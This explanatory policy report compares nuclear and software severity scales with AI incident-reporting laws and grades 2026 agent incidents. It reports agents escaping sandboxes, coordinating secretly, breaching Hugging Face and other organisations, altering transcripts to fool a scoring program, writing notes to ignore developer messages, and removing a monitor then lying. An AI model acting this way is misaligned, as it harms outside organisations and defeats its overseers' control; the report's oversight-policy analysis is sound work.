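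The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) exists to help experts, journalists and the public understand each other. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using the scale to trigger emergency action or to compare the safety of facilities, organisations or countries. Serious events are too rare for fair comparisons, and countries report minor ones differently. Frontier labs would also have too few serious incidents to compare fairly. A lab that averages three a year would, by chance alone, have one or none in about 20% of years and five or more in about 18%.

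Ratings can also change as facts come in. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant at Level 4. It raised the rating to Level 5 a week later and to Level 7 in April, when it had estimates of the total release, most of which had occurred in March. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, when the rating was still 4. Similarly, it would be a mistake for a lab to wait for a final severity rating before stopping its agents.

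The scale is also crude at the top. Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. A tenfold difference normally separates one level from the next, but both accidents are rated Level 7.

### The score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10, which helps companies decide what to fix first. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a formula converts the answers into a score. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and higher scores are "critical".

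The CVSS formula always gives the same score for the same answers, but people's answers differ. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to assess common types of flaw. Their answers were among the least consistent on "Scope", which asks whether a flaw in one component affects others beyond its security boundary. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes.

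The answer about scope can change the severity level. Suppose a browser flaw gives an attacker complete control once a victim visits a malicious page. If two analysts agree on the other seven answers, the one who marks the scope "unchanged" gets a score of 8.8, which is high, and the one who marks it "changed" gets 9.6, which is critical.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants assessed two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity than they had before. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) differed from the first. Two labs could therefore disagree about an incident even if both reported it honestly.

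Accuracy didn't improve with years of using CVSS. Only 11 participants had taken the official course for version 3.1, too few to conclude much about training. People who consulted the documentation as they scored did better, but 30% had never read it. Wunder and colleagues attributed most of the inconsistency to the questions themselves. Some users also worked backwards from the score they wanted, and one reported choosing an arbitrary answer to force a "low" rating. A lab that expected bad publicity from a high grade would have a stronger reason to do this.

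Version 4.0 of CVSS, released after the study, replaced the Scope question with easier, separate questions about damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems.

### Using one scale in many institutions

A shared scale needs questions that raters can answer from records. "How many safeguards did the agent get past?" is a better question than "How dangerous was the agent?", provided the standard defines a safeguard. The scale also needs worked examples, which fill much of the INES manual. Raters need to be able to consult these examples while rating, since the CVSS study suggests people won't remember them.

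It helps to have one official rater for each event. Almost 80 countries have a national officer for INES. When radioactive material causes an accident in transit between countries, the country where the consequences occur is usually best placed to rate it. If only the packaging or the paperwork failed, the country that sent the material generally provides the rating. Under a similar rule, if an American lab's agent damaged a server in Germany, German officials would rate the incident. If the agent got out of its sandbox but reached nobody else's systems, American officials would rate it.

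INES excludes malicious acts and other security events. This rule would be a poor fit for AI, because many AI incidents are both a safety failure at the lab and a security breach for someone else. A standard that copied the exclusion could leave out incidents in which AI agents hack.

### What developers have to report

AI laws define which incidents developers must report and set shorter deadlines for the urgent ones, but no AI law yet has a full severity scale.

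The EU's AI Act makes reporting serious incidents mandatory, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. California's SB 53 is in force (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a "critical safety incident" as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives SB 315's deadlines, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* summarises the events it covers.

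| Rule | What counts | Deadline, and when the clock starts | Who is told | Internal use | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | (a) Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; (b) a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights; (c) a death; (d) serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | (a) 2 days, (b) 5 days, (c) 10 days, (d) 15 days, from when the developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No separate category, but the Code covers a model's whole life cycle | Not by themselves, though reports of serious incidents include data on related near misses |
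| California SB 53 | (a) Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; (b) harm from a catastrophic risk; (c) loss of control that causes death or injury; (d) a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes, and the report says whether internal use was involved | Only (d) |
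| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Yes, as in California | Only (d) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Includes unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control and signs of materially greater catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Yes, and large developers also submit summaries of internal-use risks | Those that signal materially greater catastrophic risk |

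The reporting rules depend mostly on harm that has already happened. In California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident unless somebody is hurt, whereas the EU Code expects a report within five days of a serious breach of this kind. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent's cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

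The deception category suits automated research best because it concerns what an incident reveals about control. But it applies only if the model deceives its own developer, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and thereby demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that openly exploited a security gap would not qualify. One that secretly changed a few test results might not either, since lawyers could dispute whether that had made a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger California's law, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

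Officials might still learn of some near misses from risk summaries. California and New York require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These cover risk in general, though, so a lab could describe its safeguards without listing each time an agent got past one.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a lab learns on 1 March that its agent was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. By 4 March it has good reason to believe that the breach is also a critical safety incident under the state laws, and on 20 March it formally concludes that it is. The EU report is due by 6 March and New York's by 7 March. California's is due by 19 March if the lab "discovered" the incident when it had good evidence, but by 4 April if discovery means the formal conclusion. New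 York's reference to reasonable belief is better for a common standard because a lab can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation.

The EU sets a shorter deadline for reporting disruption of infrastructure than for reporting a death. This makes sense as a ranking of urgency, since officials may still be able to limit a power cut, but it would be strange as a ranking of severity. A standard should rate urgency and severity separately, so that a lab can report an urgent event before anyone knows how severe it is. California and New York both let developers amend their first report, which is similar to replacing a provisional INES rating with a final one.

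INES ratings are meant for the public, but labs currently grade severity privately. Under OpenAI's internal incident response plan, staff decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, then check whether any law requires a report. The public will also learn little from reports made to California and New York, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

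Both states can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own rules if its incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. CAISI could therefore write guidance with severity levels, and the states could accept it without waiting for Congress, though New York would still require copies of the reports. A weaker voluntary scale from the labs would not qualify.

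### Efforts to widen reporting

OpenAI has asked for broader rules since the Hugging Face break-in. In August it called on California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, as part of OpenAI's push for national rules, Lehane wrote that developers should have to promptly notify affected parties in writing when a model in development or evaluation circumvents another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

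This would not require an injury, which is a big improvement on the state laws. But the notice would go to the victim rather than to a regulator, and it would have to be "prompt" without any fixed deadline. An agent that disabled its own lab's monitoring would not trigger the notice, since no other organisation would be affected. Lehane supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but says OpenAI is still working out which ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that OpenAI was asking for a duty to report the kind of problem it had just had.

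The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items that a report can contain, including the severity and type of harm, and most of them are optional. Countries can use the framework to exchange reports in the same format, but it doesn't oblige anyone to file one. The OECD calls an event an "incident" if an AI system has led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

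"Hazard" is a very broad category. The OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution*, an entry in its public incident monitor, covers news reports that Pachocki and the UN warned about self-improving AI. The monitor labels the warnings a hazard and lists "Physical (death)" among the harm types. An AI system generated the explanation for the label, and the OECD cautions that the monitor's contents are not its official views. Still, the label fits the definition reasonably well. If an essay about a danger and an agent that escapes from its sandbox both count as hazards, the number of hazards will rise whenever people write more about AI. A standard for research incidents should require a specific event, with a date and a system involved.

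Governments also need a quick way to talk to each other. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an AI incident channel with China, Axios reported. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither government seems to have published criteria for using the channel.

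A severity grade would be of limited use in the first hour of such a call. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. They would need to know that it was an accident, which systems the agent had reached and whether anyone had stopped it. The threshold for calling should therefore be low, and the grade can be assigned later.

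### One grade or several

A standard could combine everything about an incident into one grade, as INES does, or grade harm, loss of control and spread separately. Harm is the damage done. Loss of control is how far the agent got past the safeguards meant to stop it. Spread is how far the effects travelled, including into other models. The following levels are an invented example.

| Grade | Harm | Loss of control | Spread |
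|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The first safeguard held | One agent's run |
| 1 | Minor and quickly repaired | The agent got past one safeguard, and another stopped it automatically | Several runs or agents |
| 2 | Serious financial or data loss | The agent got past every automatic safeguard, and a person stopped it | Another model, through training data or grading |
| 3 | Injury or major damage | Nobody noticed until the agent had finished | Systems outside the lab |
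| 4 | Deaths or damage on a catastrophic scale | People tried to stop the agent and could not | Effects that nobody can fully trace or reverse |

If an agent follows its instructions but ships a faulty update to a hospital, and a patient is injured, the incident scores 3 for harm, 0 for control and 3 for spread. If an agent secretly rewrites the safety test for its successor, and nobody notices until the successor has been trained, the incident scores 0 for harm, 3 for control and 2 for spread.

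A scale based on harm alone would not register the second incident. Averaging the scores would give the first incident 2.0 and the second 1.7, making the second look slightly milder. The INES method of taking the highest score would give both a 3. That is fairer, but it hides that the hospital case calls for better software testing, while the other calls for a search through everything that agent and its successor have touched.

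INES would also cap the second incident because it had no actual consequences. The cap is sensibly meant to stop the public from confusing a scare with a disaster, but it suits automated research less well because the consequences may come later, in a model trained on the corrupted work. A standard that graded harm separately from control wouldn't need a cap, because the incident's harm grade would stay at 0 while its control grade could go as high as the facts justified.

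A single grade is easy for a minister or a journalist to remember, and a law can attach a duty to it. Separate grades also give raters more to disagree about. If two raters agree 80% of the time on each of three grades, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three about 51% of the time. But with separate grades, raters can see whether they disagree about the damage or about the safeguards, which a single grade would hide.

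It is probably best to publish all three grades and use the highest to set the reporting deadline. An incident with no harm but a control grade of 2 would then reach a regulator as quickly as a serious data loss. INES's extra level for common causes is also worth copying, because a lab may run thousands of copies of the same model, and a trick that worked for one agent may work for all of them.

The standard would also need a rule for missing evidence. If an agent deleted the logs, the lab could not show how many safeguards the agent had bypassed, and recording only the failures it could prove would produce a low grade. The lab should provisionally record the highest grade it can't rule out, and lower it if better evidence turns up. Otherwise labs that keep poor records would appear safer than labs that keep good ones.

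## Grading the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents used outside computer systems without authorisation. Four of these incidents are a reasonable test of shared severity levels: an attack on Hugging Face, the takeover of a German wiki, access to an Australian Medicare portal, and breaches of three organisations during tests by Anthropic. Even honest raters would disagree about them, partly because the existing rules use different criteria and partly because important facts are missing.

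### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test, ExploitGym, in sandboxes that should have isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another, traded discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

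Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service that supplies software packages, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

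OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board. The technical report shows that other responders had known about it for eight days.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, by which time the agents had started attacking OpenAI's own research network. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, informed Hugging Face the same day and went public on 21 July. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The National Law Review's account is harsher, saying that the developer detected nothing until one of the targets began tracking the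 attack. OpenAI did detect its agents' later activity itself, but only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers disagree somewhat with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to cheat by looking up solutions online, but the researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. If the researchers are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

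Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the investigators to events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. On either account, the training incidents in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's network and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but much less of when OpenAI's staff could have stopped them.

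### The other three incidents

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

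The dispute is over why OpenAI did not disclose the activity. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI answered that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both accounts can be true, and together they show that how a company categorises an incident can determine whether the public hears about it.

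In June an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The incident's severity depends largely on whether the agent could see patients' records.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

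### How the incidents grade

The table applies the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the invented scheme from the discussion of severity scales. That scheme grades harm, loss of control and spread from 0 to 4. The grades and legal readings are unofficial judgements. A range means the answer depends on a missing fact or an unclear definition.

| Incident | EU Code | SB 53 | Harm | Loss of control | Spread |
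|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not reportable | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| German wiki | No clear category | Not reportable | 1 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Medicare portal | A serious breach if the agent reached sensitive data | Probably not reportable | 0–2 | 1–3 | 3 |
| Three organisations | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not reportable | 1–2 | 0–3 | 3 |

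SB 53 depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic damage, so it treats the attack on Hugging Face much like the posts on an abandoned wiki. That could change because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, wrongly believing that the scoring program would check how they had solved the task. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, unless it does so in a test meant to provoke deception. A prosecutor could argue that this exception doesn't apply because ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than the company's controls, and that a few altered records didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

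The EU Code fits the Hugging Face incident better, but the reporting deadline depends on which event counts. If it is the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, because it learned of its models' involvement on 20 July. If the takeover of OpenAI's own package service was already a serious breach, and OpenAI knew on 5 July that its agents were behind it, the report was due on 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Lawyers could also dispute whether the Code covers the internal research model that did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part too.

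The wiki incident is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that it fits none of the Code's categories cleanly, because the Code has no category for misaligned behaviour that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm.

The three-part scheme registers the wiki incident, but it scores all four incidents 3 for spread because they all reached systems outside the lab. If the highest grade set the reporting deadline, thousands of posts on a site that almost nobody used would have to be reported as quickly as stolen production credentials. A better scale would separate writing to a public page from getting inside a private system.

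The harm grade of 2 is also debatable. It reflects the stolen credentials and private code, but OpenAI describes the private data its agents obtained from Hugging Face as "limited", which might suggest a 1.

The grades for control are ambiguous in the Anthropic case. Suppose the misconfiguration left the agents with internet access and they thought they were attacking practice targets. They would not have bypassed any safeguard, which suggests a grade of 0. But if nobody noticed until they had finished, the same scheme gives a 3. A standard would have to count a missing safeguard as a failed one, because otherwise a lab could get a better grade by not installing safeguards.

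The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that in October the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in training and evaluation. The agencies offer another test by defining a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's task limits or human oversight measures. This definition covers the Hugging Face incident, and probably the wiki incident, without requiring proof of injury. It might not cover agents that attacked a real company while following instructions in a misconfigured test.

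### OpenAI's reporting framework

After the wiki report, OpenAI admitted that there was no clear standard for such cases. The company wrote in a post, quoted by Gizmodo, that it was "past time for us to define standards". Its governance framework of May 2026 already had a section on critical safety incidents and external reporting, so the missing standards were mostly for incidents below the legal thresholds.

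OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. An employee who thinks the company has wrongly decided not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

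Incidents that affect outsiders will often fall on this last track, so some of the worst could have the loosest deadlines. OpenAI has the option of publishing an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and making that compulsory would solve much of the problem. Its handling of the Hugging Face incident shows that this is feasible, as the company went public a day after making the connection and published its technical report five weeks later.

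The six reports that came with the framework would have missed its targets by a wide margin. OpenAI described them as covering the past six months, but the earliest case dated from October 2025. None had an outside victim on the scale of Hugging Face. In the case most relevant to automated research, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote summaries for itself to read later in the task and included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

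Anthropic's record is mixed too. It announced its three breaches itself, whereas outsiders uncovered the wiki episode. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face, but at least three months after the earliest breach. Its date doesn't show whether Anthropic met the EU Code's deadline, which applies to a confidential report.

OpenAI is developing a separate plan for escalation inside the company. In August it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It wants responses to vary by severity, and eventually wants the most severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. By October its top level was P0, the only one that paged the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

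OpenAI therefore uses one system to decide whom to alert and another to decide when to tell the public. Neither would let an outsider compare two incidents. A shared scale could connect the two systems, for example by requiring an initial notice within a few days of any P0 alert that turns out to be real.

### Decisions to stop

OpenAI's staff decided three times whether to stop much the same behaviour. On 27 June they let the run continue. On 5 July they shut down the package service, and hacking tests resumed two days later. After 19 July the company stopped the evaluation, quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

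The response became stronger as the damage grew, although the loss of control was already visible in June. On the three-part scheme, the 27 June alert would have scored 0 for harm but at least 2 for control, because the agents had got past the automatic safeguards and only a person could still have stopped them. A rule that stopped every run that reached control grade 2 would have interrupted this one two weeks before the break-in. The pause might only have delayed the attack, since agents found new ways out within days of the July repairs. But if the rule had also required staff to explain the behaviour before restarting, they would have had a reason to investigate the message board.

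The August pause is weaker evidence of what a severity grade leads to, because OpenAI was also responding to Astra's hacking ability. A reporter quoted by Mowshowitz says Altman gave a broader reason, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also does not appear to have had a published rule linking a particular grade to a pause. The same is true of the later decisions to pause internal training and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI attributes to needing more time to meet its safety standards.

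The pauses show that a high grade could be expensive. OpenAI says its response caused significant cost and delay to its frontier research. If a standard required a pause at control grade 3, receiving a 3 instead of a 2 would cost a lab millions of dollars, so someone other than the lab should assign the final grade.

### Whether public grades would discourage reporting

A lab that expects a bad public grade may report less or avoid looking for incidents. It has legal as well as commercial reasons for caution. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web says that 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved.

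The same pressure can affect outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in credits to run OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less need to worry about future invitations.

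OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki episode even though there was no public grading, which is evidence against the objection. According to The Business Times, the company has acknowledged other incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. Whether hiding an incident saves a lab money depends on the chance of exposure. For example, if disclosure would cost $10 million in lost business and exposure after hiding the incident would cost $40 million, hiding it is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 25%. If protection for early reports cuts the cost of disclosure to $4 million, that threshold falls to 10%.

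Aviation offers a model for such protection. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and the regulator generally won't penalise an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Removing names would work less well for AI, because there are so few frontier labs that the details of an incident would often identify the company.

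Confidential reports to a government are more practical. The EU already handles serious incidents this way, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. If the reports stayed secret forever, though, other labs could not learn from them and the public could not tell whether the regulator had acted. A reasonable compromise would be a confidential notice within days and a public grade after a fixed period long enough to repair the flaw. Labs that report early could get lower penalties but no protection from victims' claims.

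Public grades would also need a warning against using their number to estimate how often models misbehave. OpenAI attached a similar warning to its six reports.

### Lessons for recursive self-improvement

In its September proposal, OpenAI said that the attack on Hugging Face was not a direct result of RSI. The agents were taking a hacking test, not building a new model. But the case shows how one round of AI training can pass a fault on to later work. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the hacking test. The model had also trained while the first message board existed, and its agents built a new one after OpenAI removed the first.

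If such a model helped to train its successor, it could pass on the fault before anyone noticed it. The three-part scheme would handle this badly because it gives a 2 for spread to another model and a 3 for spread to outside systems. A single grade of 3 for Hugging Face therefore does not show whether the fault also reached other models. For automated research, a standard should record the two kinds of spread separately.

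Finding out whether a fault has spread takes time. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts. A lab that let the model keep working on its successor during the investigation would risk having to retrain both.

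Investigators will also depend on AI to read the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A lab that automated more of its research would have far more records to search, and its agents might have altered some of them. Any grade for loss of control therefore depends on logs that the agents under investigation can't edit.

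## Standards compared with licensing and pre-release approval

A government can learn from a severity grade that a lab has lost control of its agents, but the grade doesn't give anyone the power to stop the lab. OpenAI's September proposal deliberately creates no such power. InfoCom reports that OpenAI does not intend its standards as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release review or model approval. A government that found voluntary standards too weak could choose any of these three separate arrangements.

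### One model under four regimes

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 April. The next day, agents running on that model start work on its successor, and the lab plans to sell the model from 1 July. Under a technical standard, the lab's monitors should catch at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. In June, testers find that they catch 70.

If the standard is voluntary, a lab can release a model that fails the assessment. Only the lab's own managers can block the release, and the worst they face for ignoring the result is bad publicity or expulsion from the body that runs the standard.

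Under mandatory testing without a veto, the law requires the lab to let a government body run the test before 1 July and to publish the result. The lab can be fined for avoiding the test, but not for failing it, and it can still release the model once it has published its score of 70.

With pre-release approval, the lab can't sell the model until an agency agrees. The agency sees the score of 70 and refuses, so the lab has to improve its monitors. But the agents have been working on the successor since 2 April, and the refusal doesn't affect that work.

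A lab needs a development licence before it starts training. The model doesn't exist yet, so the agency has no test results and has to judge the lab's record, security and safety case for the training run. It can attach conditions, such as reaching 95 before any agent uses the model for research, and can suspend the licence if the lab breaks them.

| Regime | Who can say no | Stage | Evidence | Penalty | If nobody decides |
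|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The lab | Any | The lab's tests, or outside tests it agrees to | Bad publicity or expulsion from the scheme | The lab goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | The lab | Before release | Government tests with published results | A fine for avoiding the test | The lab goes ahead |
| Pre-release approval | An agency | Before release | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Fines or removal from the market | The lab waits |
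| Licence to develop | An agency | Before and during training | The lab's record and safety case, then tests | Loss of the licence, fines or prosecution | The lab waits |

The last column matters because a new agency will probably be short of staff. Its delays would not affect the lab under the first two regimes, but could hold up a safe model for months under the other two.

### Research before release

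Even a strict release rule can fail to cover automated research. In the example, the agents have 90 days to work on the successor before the agency's decision takes effect. If they double the pace of research, the lab does about six months' worth of its earlier work in that time. A lab that used its best model only internally would never need approval.

Months can pass between a model's training and its release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Company documents tend to focus on released models. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers released models but includes internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

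A government could require a check before training or internal use rather than before release, but it would have to make many more decisions. Suppose a lab releases four frontier models a year and starts 200 large training runs or new internal uses. At two weeks per review, one team could check the releases in eight weeks, while checking the training runs and internal uses would take eight teams working all year.

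### Existing rules and OpenAI's June blueprint

The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September is a voluntary standard. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no law enforces it. The accord gives the government no penalty to impose if a signatory dismisses its auditor.

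Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the state's law as requiring independent verification of key disclosures. Such an audit checks whether a lab does what it said it would do. A lab that promised to catch 60 of 100 acts of sabotage would pass if it caught 70.

OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law proposes mandatory testing without a veto. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risks, "not … approve or block deployments". Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, developers could release the model without penalty.

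The blueprint would penalise companies that broke their transparency, reporting and safety obligations. But as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* points out, it is unclear what would happen if an evaluation suggested a model was too dangerous to release. A company that published the warning and released the model anyway might have met every duty the blueprint spells out.

The blueprint's provisions on RSI are better suited to automated research because they don't depend on a release. Developers would give CAISI measurements of their progress towards RSI, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also look at how labs use and monitor powerful models internally. Officials would know much more about automated research than they do now, but they would need a further law to stop any of it.

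The European Union already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

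A provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the EU's regime falls between mandatory testing and pre-release approval. The lab in the example could start selling on 1 July, and the Commission could order it to stop later. Such an order would have little effect on an open model, because people would already have copies.

The Act's reach into research is less certain. The Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, excludes models used purely for internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers a model used only to help build its successor.

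### Amodei's proposals on pacing

Anthropic's position moved towards licensing during 2026. The company had mostly supported transparency laws, but in June it called for mandatory third-party testing and an agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Amodei modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs.

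In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

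Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study them. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want to halt training.

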